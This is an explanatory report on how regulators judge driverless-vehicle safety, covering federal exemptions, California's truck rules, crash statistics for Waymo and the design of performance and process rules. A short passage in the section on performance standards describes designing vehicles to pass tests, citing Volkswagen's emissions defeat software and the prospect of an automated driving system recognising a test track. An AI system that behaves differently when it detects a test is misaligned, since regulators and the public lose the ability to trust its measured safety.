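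Tesla has avoided both the cap and the conditions by certifying the Cybercab itself, the electric-vehicle site EVXL noted in *Tesla Cybercab Clears EPA Certification With 219 HP* (2026). In its audit, NHTSA wants to know whether Tesla decided that some requirements don't apply to the car, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). NHTSA sent 21 questions, and Rivers (2026) found in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of Tesla's answers contains no information. If NHTSA accepts Tesla's reading, Zoox spent about three years seeking a permission it didn't need, which would show that an outdated rule can penalise a company for reading it cautiously.

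### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA's longer-term answer is to rewrite the standards. Its June 2026 brake proposal keeps the stopping distances but redefines where they start. For a car with a pedal, the distance starts where the driver presses it, but for a vehicle without one, it would start where the ADS sends the electronic command to brake (Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In July, NHTSA added mirrors, lighting, stability control and several other standards to the list for revision, and said that individual exemptions might become unnecessary once the work was complete (*Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*).

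Ending exemptions would also end the conditions attached to them. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters he expected the first federal standards for automated driving systems by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. If the rules on pedals and wipers change sooner, a company in Zoox's position could grow without limit while no federal rule covers how its vehicles drive.

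NHTSA's AV STEP program might have filled part of that gap. Proposed in January 2025, it would have offered companies a route to exemptions in return for reporting and public disclosure. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026 because few companies were likely to join. Crowell & Moring quotes a carmakers' association warning that for most applicants the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits. Because the program was voluntary, companies could have avoided any delay by staying out, but then it wouldn't have supervised them. The National Safety Council, a charity, wanted it to be mandatory.

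### California's weight limit

When the California DMV wrote its first rules for testing driverless vehicles in 2014, it excluded every vehicle of 10,001 pounds or more, including 80,000-pound tractor-trailers and many delivery trucks and shuttle buses. The exclusion applied even to tests with a trained driver at the wheel, which the DMV allowed for cars from the beginning. The danger of a heavy truck justifies strict conditions on a test, but not a ban on testing a box truck with a professional driver ready to take over.

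Earl Adams, a former chief counsel of the federal trucking regulator who now works for the truck developer PlusAI, thinks "ban" is too strong a word for California's exclusion of autonomous trucks. In FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*, he described officials who wanted to understand heavy vehicles before regulating them. The DMV held public sessions in 2023, issued drafts in 2024 and 2025, and lifted the exclusion in April 2026. Pressure from organised labour also played a part, according to FreightWaves. The exclusion stayed in force while the rules were being drafted, so it could last 12 years without anyone deciding that it should.

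Developers went to Texas, which had allowed driverless vehicles on its roads without a special permit since 2017. By the time California opened its roads to heavy autonomous trucks, Texas was the centre of the industry's testing. California's DMV gave Aurora and Kodiak some of its first permits for heavy trucks in August 2026, as the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued over the new rules (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

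The new rules might have a milder version of the same problem. Under the December 2025 draft, a truck maker would need 500,000 test miles with a driver aboard and another 500,000 without one before commercial service. It could count up to 400,000 miles from other states toward each half million. That credit would spare an established company from repeating most of its Texas driving, while a newcomer would have to pay for the full million miles.

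Developers of driverless trucks ran into a federal rule even in Texas. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) requires the driver of a stopped truck to place warning triangles or flares on the road, which an automated driving system can't do. In 2023, Waymo and Aurora asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The FMCSA refused because they had not supplied enough safety data, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*. It gave Aurora a waiver in October 2025. A year later it granted a five-year exemption that other qualifying trucks can use, although a group representing owner-operators questioned whether the beacons are safe, as Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*.

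Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in April 2025, months before the triangle rule was waived. *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (Reason, 2025) therefore overstates the rule's effect by calling it a de facto ban. The rule was still a nuisance, and it would have become a bigger one as fleets grew. The FMCSA's first refusal was also defensible, because a driver coming over a hill at night needs to see a stopped truck in time, and the companies hadn't yet shown that a beacon would give enough warning.

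### A human on board

Some laws and proposals require a person in the vehicle whatever the evidence shows. In 2023, California's legislature passed a bill requiring a trained human operator in every heavy driverless vehicle until at least 2029. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as unnecessary because the DMV already had the authority it needed, and he vetoed a similar bill in 2024. A 2025 proposal in Boston's city council would have required a human safety specialist in every driverless vehicle. New York State already required a person at the controls when Waymo began testing in New York City in 2025. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless taxi services elsewhere in the state, but she withdrew the plan the next month for lack of legislative support.

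Supporters of these measures have a strong argument about jobs. The United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers, many of whom lack a college degree and live in places with few jobs that pay as well. Supporters also have an argument about safety. A loaded tractor-trailer takes much longer to stop than a car, and a person on board can check a shifting load or deal with a police officer. Passengers may also need help after a crash or if a vehicle stops in a dangerous place.

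The safety case for requiring a person on board is weaker if that person is there to catch the automated driving system's mistakes. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator at the wheel was streaming a television show on a phone. People find it hard to keep watching a machine that rarely requires them to step in, and it gets harder as the machine improves. Having a person to handle breakdowns and help passengers is a better idea, but one person who arrives by car could serve many vehicles.

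Requiring a human on board would remove much of the commercial reason for a driverless truck. Driver pay and benefits make up more than 40% of the cost of a truck mile, according to the American Transportation Research Institute, the industry's research body. Federal rules also let a trucker drive for only 11 hours before a 10-hour break. Dallas to Los Angeles is about 1,430 miles, or 26 hours at 55 miles an hour, so a lone driver needs two breaks and takes about 46 hours. A driverless truck that had to stop whenever its attendant reached the limit would take just as long.

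Requiring an attendant would also make driverless taxis much more expensive to run. Waymo provides half a million trips a week with 4,488 vehicles, or about 16 trips per vehicle a day. An attendant paid $25 an hour for 16 hours a day would add about $25 to each trip. That is more than the average Waymo fare in San Francisco in 2025, which the price-comparison app Obi put at about $20.

A temporary requirement to keep a driver on board differs from a permanent one because nearly every company starts testing with a driver and can make the case for removing them. Aurora put an observer back in its Texas trucks in May 2025 because the trucks' manufacturer asked for one, not because a law required it. Under a permanent mandate, a company can't remove the driver however well its vehicles drive. A legislature that mainly wants to protect drivers' incomes could instead charge a fee for each driverless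 mile, spend it on retraining or early pensions, and use safety evidence to decide whether vehicles need a driver.

### What RAND's model said about waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, estimated the harm from delay in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared three policies. The first allowed driverless vehicles on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves tested each policy in hundreds of possible futures, varying how quickly the vehicles spread and improved and how safe they eventually became.

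Kalra and Groves found that the early policy saved more lives over the long run in every scenario they tried, and over half a million more in some. It also saved more lives over the short run in nearly all of them. They assumed that vehicles would keep improving after launch, so the early policy did not leave the country with cars that were only 10% better. Road experience might also speed up the improvement.

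A much simpler calculation than RAND's shows how the number of lives saved depends on the assumptions. Suppose 40,000 Americans would die on the roads each year without driverless vehicles, close to the recent toll. Driverless vehicles take over 2% of driving in their first year and another 2% each year after that. They start 10% safer than human drivers, improve steadily to 75% safer by the tenth year, and stay there. The alternative is to wait ten years and launch them when they are 75% safer. The table gives the lives saved over 30 years, first under these assumptions and then with one changed at a time.

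| Assumption changed | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 270,000 | 126,000 |
| Vehicles start 20% more dangerous than human drivers | 266,000 | 126,000 |
| Vehicles never become more than 34% safer | 123,000 | 57,000 |
| Vehicles spread half as fast | 135,000 | 63,000 |
| Early crashes halt deployment from year 3 to year 15 | 73,000 | 126,000 |

In the first row, launching now saves 144,000 more lives, but only about 24,000 in the first ten years. The rest are saved later, because the early launch gives the vehicles a ten-year head start in adoption. The model is therefore better evidence for the value of starting adoption early than for the merit of mediocre vehicles.

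### The objections to RAND's model

One objection to an early launch is that the first vehicles might be more dangerous than human drivers. In the second row, such vehicles cause about 100 extra deaths over the first two years, and the lives saved by later improvement soon outnumber those deaths. But the calculation assumes the vehicles are fixed. If they stayed 20% more dangerous, they would cause about 1,600 extra deaths a year by the tenth year, when they would be doing a fifth of all driving. An early launch is safe only if the regulator can tell that a system isn't improving and can take it off the road. Kalra and Groves's entry test has a similar weakness, since a regulator may be unable to tell a vehicle that is 10% safer than a human driver from one that is slightly worse.

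Public backlash is the only change in the table that makes waiting the better policy, because the halt lasts longer than the wait would have. On these numbers, waiting is better only if the chance of such a halt is above about 73%. The record so far suggests that it is lower. In surveys by AAA, the motoring association, the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose from 63% to 73% after the Tempe death, but had fallen to 61% by 2025. Arizona suspended Uber's testing while Waymo carried on there, and Waymo kept growing in California after the state suspended Cruise's permits in 2023. People and officials have mostly punished the company responsible, though a crash that killed a busload of children might change that.

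Cars are replaced slowly, which halves the benefit of both policies. The average American car is more than 12 years old, so even a perfect system sold in every new car would take decades to account for most driving. Robotaxi fleets can grow faster because each vehicle covers far more miles, but they would have to replace private cars as well as taxis.

Another objection is that RAND may have expected too much of the eventual technology. In 2020 researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, examined more than 5,000 crashes and estimated that vehicles with perfect perception that never became drunk or drowsy, but otherwise drove like people, would prevent only about a third of them. The others involved mistakes such as driving too fast for the conditions, which a vehicle avoids only if its maker programs it to. The third row uses this estimate, and the early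 launch still comes out ahead. Waymo appears to have reduced crashes on city streets by considerably more than a third, so the estimate is probably too low for a cautious operator.

The assumption about the speed of deployment looks least realistic today. Kalra and Groves assumed driverless vehicles would arrive around 2020. Two percent of American driving is about 66 billion miles a year, roughly 200 times what Waymo drives now. Average human drivers would cause about four deaths a year over Waymo's present mileage, so a perfect ADS could save at most four lives a year at that scale. On the table's first set of assumptions, delaying the launch by one year leads to about 16,000 more deaths over 30 years, but only about 1,200 in the first five. The larger figure applies only if the delay pushes the whole spread of the technology back by a year.

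### Was it the rules or the technology?

Whether a rule stalls the industry depends on what companies could have done without it, and some states offer a comparison. Arizona's governor cleared the way for vehicles with nobody inside in March 2018, but Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public there until October 2020. Waymo still accounts for a tiny share of national driving. Texas passed a law allowing driverless vehicles in 2017, and Aurora made its first driverless freight runs there nearly eight years later. Developers in both states needed that time to make the systems work and to raise the money for them.

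California's weight limit therefore delayed driverless trucking by much less than its 12 years suggest. Until 2025 no company was ready to run driverless trucks commercially, so the limit held up no commercial service, although it did keep developers from testing close to their own engineers. It did more harm from spring 2025, when Aurora could carry freight without a driver in Texas but could not even test a truck in California with a driver at the wheel. That lasted about 16 months, and the mileage requirement will add to the delay. PlusAI was further behind and didn't plan to launch commercially anywhere until 2027.

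The slow federal exemptions follow the same pattern. If NHTSA had granted GM's request in 2018, GM's subsidiary Cruise still would not have been ready, since it began carrying the public without a driver only in 2022. The rule did delay Zoox, which opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and planned to start charging in August 2026, according to Vimal (2026), writing for the trade site Just Auto. That is about 11 months of lost fares on a fleet of about a hundred vehicles. The 2,500-vehicle cap has not yet constrained Zoox, but it would quickly limit any company trying to grow as fast as Waymo.

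Rules and technology can also cause a delay together. When California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, the cars had been driving into closed lanes, and a careful company might have taken them off the freeways anyway, so it would be a mistake to blame regulation for the lost trips. New York comes closer to a delay caused by rules alone, because in February 2026 Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver in several other states. But its software had driven little in northern winters, so changing the law might not have brought driverless taxis to Buffalo that year.

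## How much evidence can a regulator demand before saying yes?

A state that wants proof of safety before it admits driverless vehicles may not get it by counting crashes in test drives, because crashes are rare relative to miles driven and deaths are rarer still. Americans drive about 90 million miles for every road death, so a small fleet could drive for decades without showing whether it was deadlier than the average driver.

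### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet drives n miles and nobody dies. Its true death rate may still be well above zero, because a dangerous fleet can get lucky. If r is the death rate per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn). By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce no deaths less than 5% of the time. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. The same rule works for crashes, injuries or any other event that the fleet hasn't yet had.

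In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the regulator would then know only that the fleet was probably no deadlier than human drivers.

The 275 million miles depends partly on how much confidence the regulator wants. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% for components, which would lower the requirement to 64 million miles, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass half the time. The figure also assumes that nobody dies. With one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 580 million. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo,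 and killed a person. If a rule counts fatal crashes regardless of fault, a first death like that would add about 160 million miles to the requirement.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet that is truly 20% safer would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of a statistically significant result, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. A regulator that insisted on this proof would turn away safer vehicles along with dangerous ones. A fleet with a death rate 80% below average would need far fewer miles, with a better than 85% chance of meeting this standard after 580 million. Waymo should reach that distance around the summer of 2027 at its present pace, and no other American operator is close.

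### What California's thresholds can show

California is the only state that requires a set number of test miles, according to *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's guide to the April 2026 regulations. Before deployment, most companies must drive 50,000 miles with a test driver aboard and then another 50,000 without one. Each step requires 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

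If all 50,000 miles were free of crashes, they would rule out only crash rates above one per 16,700 miles. Waymo cites 10.5 million vehicles in police-reported crashes in 2022, when Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is one per 304,000 miles, so after 50,000 crash-free miles the true rate could still be up to 18 times the average. Driving 500,000 miles without a crash would rule out rates above one per 167,000 miles, which is nearly twice the average for all vehicles. For deaths, even 500,000 crash-free miles would rule out only rates more than 550 times the human rate.

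Requiring the miles to be crash-free wouldn't help much. A vehicle ten times as crash-prone as the average would complete 50,000 miles without a crash about one time in five, and the average human driver would fail a 500,000-mile test four times in five. California instead asks for the miles and reports of what happened during them.

The California DMV has changed what those reports contain. It used to collect "disengagements", meaning every occasion when automated driving stopped, including when a test driver took over as a precaution. It dropped them because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies now report only the cases where a fault left the system unable to drive reliably and the test driver had to step in. This measure is better but narrow. It may not include cases where the system was working normally but misjudged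 the road, and a test driver who takes over in time prevents the crash that would have counted as evidence.

Mileage thresholds are good at catching common faults. A fault that occurs once in 16,700 miles on average has a 95% chance of appearing within 50,000 miles, and one that occurs every 5,000 miles will appear about ten times. Many of the problems cities complain about are at least that common, and Waymo's cars need remote help much more often than that. The threshold is also low enough for newcomers to meet, since fifty vehicles each driving 1,000 miles a week would reach it in a week.

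The 50,000 miles also have to come from the right roads, since driving around quiet suburbs reveals little about how a vehicle will handle downtown San Francisco. In its draft, the California DMV (2025) therefore asked for miles "throughout the intended operational design domain". When truck makers count miles from other states, the DMV will check that the road types, speeds, climate and signs there are similar enough to California's.

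### From minor crashes to deaths

Evidence about frequent events accumulates faster than evidence about rare ones. The table applies the 3/n rule to four outcomes. The human-driver rates for the first three are Waymo's estimates for the streets it serves, and the death rate is the national one that Kalra and Paddock used.

| Outcome | Average human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed | Time for 50 vehicles at 1,000 miles a week each | Time for Waymo at 6 million miles a week |
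|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 16 weeks | 1 day |
| Crash that deploys an airbag | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 37 weeks | 2 days |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 5.5 years | 17 days |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 106 years | 46 weeks |

Scrapes and bumps are more frequent still, but they are hard to compare with human crashes. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour. People rarely report such contacts to the police, so nobody has a reliable human rate for them. Injuries are the most frequent outcome for which the comparison is reasonably fair.

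A driverless fleet with 80% fewer injuries than human drivers won't necessarily have 80% fewer deaths. Human drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for every death, but that ratio depends on the kinds of crash people have, and driverless vehicles have a different mix. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared 828 crashes reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported ones. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of the driverless crashes, between 19% and 56% of their share among human drivers, depending on the definitions used. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path were also less common. In the more serious rear-end collisions, the driverless vehicle was about an eighth as likely as a human-driven one to be the vehicle that hit the other.

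Jang used a language model to sort the crashes by type, and the model agreed with the structured data only 74% of the time. Its errors probably understated the single-vehicle result, but Jang couldn't check the turning result as thoroughly. Both results suggest that driverless vehicles have fewer of the crashes that are most dangerous for people. Driverless vehicles could also have some dangerous crashes that human drivers don't, and a ratio based on human driving wouldn't account for those.

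### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes the largest set of results, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its crash data come from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and its human benchmark comes from police records in the same counties. Because crowded districts have more crashes, Waymo weights the benchmark toward the areas where its own cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault and leaves out freeways.

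| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected of average drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo shows its intervals only as error bars on a graph. The counts in the table are derived from its published percentages and differences, and the table's intervals are Poisson calculations from those counts. These intervals reflect chance variation but not errors in the benchmark.

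The figures for single cities need more care. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, average drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, so zero is a strong result. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) estimated that average drivers would have had 1.2 over the 5.4 million miles driven by March, and they would have had zero about 30% of the time. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quoted in its announcement, thought the consistency across cities strengthened the conclusions. Waymo's injury rate does vary little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, which explains most of the difference between Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 65% reduction in Los Angeles.

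Other people cause many of the remaining crashes. A journalist reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes for Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* and thought the company was most clearly at fault when a car's front wheel came off in Austin. A test of the driving software would not have caught that mechanical failure.

In the main outside check, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, they counted 64 such crashes involving Waymo, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Because the count is so small, chance alone means the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 59% to 75%. According to IIHS's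 *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), injury crashes were 81% rarer, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used liability claims instead, which avoids relying on what people tell the police. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The bodily-injury figure is based on two claims, where about 26 were expected.

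### Which human drivers?

Streetsblog SF (2026), a news site that campaigns for safer streets, reported the IIHS results under a headline that called the bar set by human drivers "way too low". The average includes people who drive drunk, tired or while reading their phones. Alcohol was a factor in about 41% of American road deaths when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is unknown.

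The objection matters less for Waymo than it might for a weaker system. If sober, attentive drivers had half the average injury rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower. Sober, attentive drivers would have to be more than five times as safe as the average to match Waymo. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with people driving recent car models, which have better safety equipment, and the reductions changed little, to 86% and 90%.

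The average driver is a sensible benchmark for deciding whether to admit a fleet, because the fleet will replace roughly average drivers. A stricter benchmark is better for judging whether the company could reasonably have avoided a particular crash. Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab says in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) that driverless vehicles would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. That is partly a judgement about what the public will accept, which crash data can't settle. The human benchmark also rises as cars get safer. American deaths per mile fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013, so a fleet that matches today's drivers may be below average in a decade.

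### Crashes that nobody reports

Operators of driverless vehicles must report even small crashes to NHTSA, but NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage. Waymo therefore raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the unreported 32%. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

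The IIHS researchers instead discarded reports of minor crashes from the driverless side, which required them to judge each report. Waymo's advantage was smallest in San Francisco, at 35%, although Waymo finds its largest reduction in injuries there. This may be because San Francisco's police record fewer minor crashes than other forces do, which would make the city's human drivers look safer than they are. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

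Both methods depend on what companies write. In 18% of the airbag deployment crashes in Jang's data, the written account left out the airbag and described a crash that looked too minor to report. Anyone who sorts crashes mainly by reading those accounts will miss some serious ones. The output of Jang's language model also tended to follow the company's version of events. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact suggested that the driverless vehicle had hit the other one, but the model classified only seven that way.

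Empty cars complicate the injury figures too. Jang found nobody aboard in 52% of driverless crashes, and an empty car has no occupants to hurt. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in how often driverless and human crashes caused an injury. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. This is a good answer on how well the cars avoid crashes, but it doesn't help predict injuries when more seats are full.

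Driverless vehicles also add miles by driving empty between passengers. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before it caused more crashes than it prevented, which understates the margin. At an 82% lower crash rate, each trip could take more than five times as many miles before the benefit disappeared.

### New software and unusual roads

Waymo pools the results of every software version it has run without a driver because, it says, dividing the data by version would leave too few crashes in each part. Reimer cautions that many of the miles were driven by a system that has since changed. More than a third of all the miles date from the first half of 2026, which reduces this problem a little.

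A bad update would show up sooner in common kinds of crash than in rare ones. At six million miles a week, Waymo's record implies about four injury crashes a week. If an update doubled that rate, there would be about 32 in a month instead of 16, which would be hard to attribute to chance. Serious crashes happen about once every 15 weeks, so an update that tripled them could go unnoticed for half a year. A company with 50 vehicles might need years to detect a bad update.

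An average can also hide a serious fault in one setting. Suppose closed lanes and roadworks account for one mile in a thousand, and Waymo's cars injure people there at ten times the average human rate. Waymo's overall injury rate would rise by about 0.04 per million miles. The current rate is 0.67, with a margin of error of about 0.1 either way, so the rise would be too small to detect.

In November, California found fault with Waymo over incidents in closed lanes, which the company said caused no collisions or injuries, according to Sataua. The incidents took place on freeways, which Waymo's published comparison excludes, so the 82% figure doesn't bear on California's decision. The figure also doesn't cover snow, which is rare in all five areas, or harm done without contact, such as a stopped car holding up a fire engine.

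### What miles can answer, and what needs other tests

A regulator can get some evidence while a service is still small. About 50,000 miles of driving will reveal common faults such as needless braking and blocked lanes. After about two million driverless miles, a newcomer as safe as Waymo and driving on similar streets would have an 85% chance of showing that it has fewer injury crashes than average drivers. Fifty vehicles could drive that far in 40 weeks. Because those miles must be driverless, the regulator has to allow some driverless operation before it can have this evidence.

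Track tests and simulation are better suited to rare situations. The 3/n rule applies to trials as well as miles, so 300 trials without a failure show that a vehicle fails less than about 1% of the time. If a child runs out from behind a parked van once every 10,000 miles, 300 trials of that situation provide as many encounters as three million miles of driving. The trials must differ in speed, light, distance and the child's path, because software that passes one test may pass the identical test 300 times. The same method would work for lane closures, with cones set out in a few hundred different layouts.

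Simulation can cover more variations than a test track, but its results depend on how well the developer has modelled other people's behaviour. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids mistakes people make, but the reconstructions can't reveal mistakes that only software would make, because they start from human crashes.

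A regulator can measure deaths and the effects of later updates only after release, and to do so it needs to know how far each fleet has driven. The federal crash-reporting order doesn't require companies to report mileage. Only Waymo volunteers it, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. Teoh and colleagues also warned that sorting crash reports by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow. California now has standard forms for miles, crashes and hard braking. According to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), applicants for a testing permit must also name their software version, so that the department can track risks by version. To track those risks using crash rates, the department would also need the miles driven by each version, with freeways counted separately from city streets.

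## Should the rule fix a design, a result or a process?

Problems with a driverless vehicle can take months or years to show up in crash rates, so a rule also needs requirements that a regulator can check sooner. An equipment rule requires a specific part, such as a mirror. A performance standard requires a result, such as stopping within a certain distance, and lets the maker decide how to achieve it. A process rule requires the company to look for dangers, deal with them and document the work, usually in a safety case.

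| | Equipment rule | Performance standard | Process rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly it dates | Quickly, once a maker finds another way to do the job | Slowly for braking, faster where the tests cover only dangers known at the time | Slowest, because it names few parts or numbers |
| Burden on new entrants | Small for a conventional vehicle, sometimes prohibitive for a new design | The cost of testing | Mostly fixed costs such as staff and audits, which weigh most on small companies |
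| What the regulator must know | Whether the part is there | What to measure, and which number is safe | Enough to find a hole in an engineer's argument |
| Where the industry can bend it | Getting its own product written into the rule | Lobbying over the number, or building for the test | Choosing the assumptions and the evidence |

### Naming the equipment or setting the result

An inspector can enforce an equipment rule by checking for the required part, but the rule may not suit the next design. NHTSA had to evaluate 81 of its existing standards to find out how they apply to vehicles with an ADS, according to its *Technical Translation Research* (2025).

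A new equipment rule could become outdated just as fast. Suppose Congress, worried about crashes at night, required every driverless vehicle to carry lidar. Waymo's cars have it and Tesla relies on cameras, so the law would settle an engineering dispute in Waymo's favour and guarantee lidar makers a market. It might also achieve little, since Waymo's cars had lidar when they drove into closed freeway lanes. Equipment rules work better for parts that people other than the carmaker need. Crash investigators need a data recorder, for example, and passengers need a way to make the car stop and let them out.

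Performance standards work better for new designs. A car's stopping distance matters whether a person or a computer applies the brakes, so NHTSA can drop the requirement for a brake pedal and keep the required stopping distances. Good driving is harder to put into numbers. In 2021 the EU was drafting rules that used a fixed "time to collision" (the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing) for lane changes and other manoeuvres. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a technology trade association, objected that a fixed value can be excessive.

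A rule requiring a time to collision of at least two seconds would forbid some ordinary stops and allow dangerous tailgating. A car that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, and stops 2 metres behind a queue has a time to collision of only about 1.4 seconds at one moment on the way. But a car driving 5 metres behind another at 70 miles an hour would pass as long as both held the same speed, because the gap wouldn't be closing.

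Drafters can replace the number with a general term. The EU draft also required the ADS to leave "sufficient space" between itself and the vehicle in front, according to *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021). That wording does not forbid harmless stops, but the maker and the regulator may disagree about what is sufficient.

Makers also design vehicles to pass the test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. American regulators exposed this in 2015, after researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road. An ADS could recognise a test track too. If the list of tests is short, a company can design for those tests without cheating. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, complained that the tests in a later EU draft mostly concerned other vehicles,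 although the rule would cover city streets full of pedestrians and cyclists.

NHTSA's planned standards for driving would also be performance standards. The agency intends to ask for comments on which "behavioral competencies" to require and how to test them, Claims Journal reported. Its administrator, Morrison, wants a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. That certainty protects newcomers from arbitrary decisions by officials, but a company that can predict every detail of a test can also prepare its software for it. NHTSA could publish the range of speeds, road layouts and lighting in advance, then draw the trials at random from that range.

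### A safety case for the school bus

Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-testing company HORIBA MIRA, proposed that makers of driverless vehicles submit a safety case to the regulator. The safety case would describe the vehicle and its operation, the analysis of its dangers, the test results and the company's safety management system. It would also contain a "safety argument" explaining why this evidence is enough to support the company's claims.

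Waymo's handling of school buses is a good example of how such an argument can fail. Claims Journal noted that the company's vehicles repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Waymo recalled its software over this in December 2025, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported more violations after the update. The safety case that follows is invented.

Suppose a company that developed its vehicles in California wants to start a service in Texas. Its safety case claims that the vehicle stops for a school bus with flashing red lights and waits until the lights go off. The argument splits this into four smaller claims:

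1. The vehicle detects the bus and its lights early enough.
2. It works out that the law requires it to stop.
3. It stops before reaching the bus.
4. It stays there until the lights go off, and if it is unsure it asks a remote assistant while it waits.

The company's evidence includes 300 trials on a test track in California, in which the vehicle detected the lights from at least 80 metres away and stopped every time. At 35 miles an hour, a vehicle that takes a second to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop, so 80 metres looks ample. The company also searched the logs of two million miles of driving and found no case of a vehicle passing a bus with its lights flashing.

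A reviewer might use the operating domain and the traffic law to list the situations in which the claim has to hold, then look for evidence about each. The operating domain includes roads with a 45 mph limit. At that speed the vehicle needs about 88 metres, more than the trials showed it had.

The trials left a bigger gap because traffic law differs between the two states. On a road with two lanes each way, California lets drivers coming toward the bus keep going. Texas makes them stop unless a barrier or median divides the road, and a central turning lane doesn't count. None of the 300 trials had the vehicle meeting a bus on such a road, because in California it would have been right to keep going. The software may therefore have learned to keep going, which would be illegal in Austin if the road had no barrier or median.

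The clean logs could miss violations because the company searched them for buses that the software had recognised. If the software mistook a bus for a parked truck, the log would record a truck. The reviewer therefore needs evidence from a source other than the vehicle. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, and the district used the footage to document Waymo's violations.

The safety case has two remaining weaknesses. It doesn't include how often remote assistants answer wrongly. And 300 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%, so a fleet that meets 500 stopped school buses a week could still pass five of them illegally each week.

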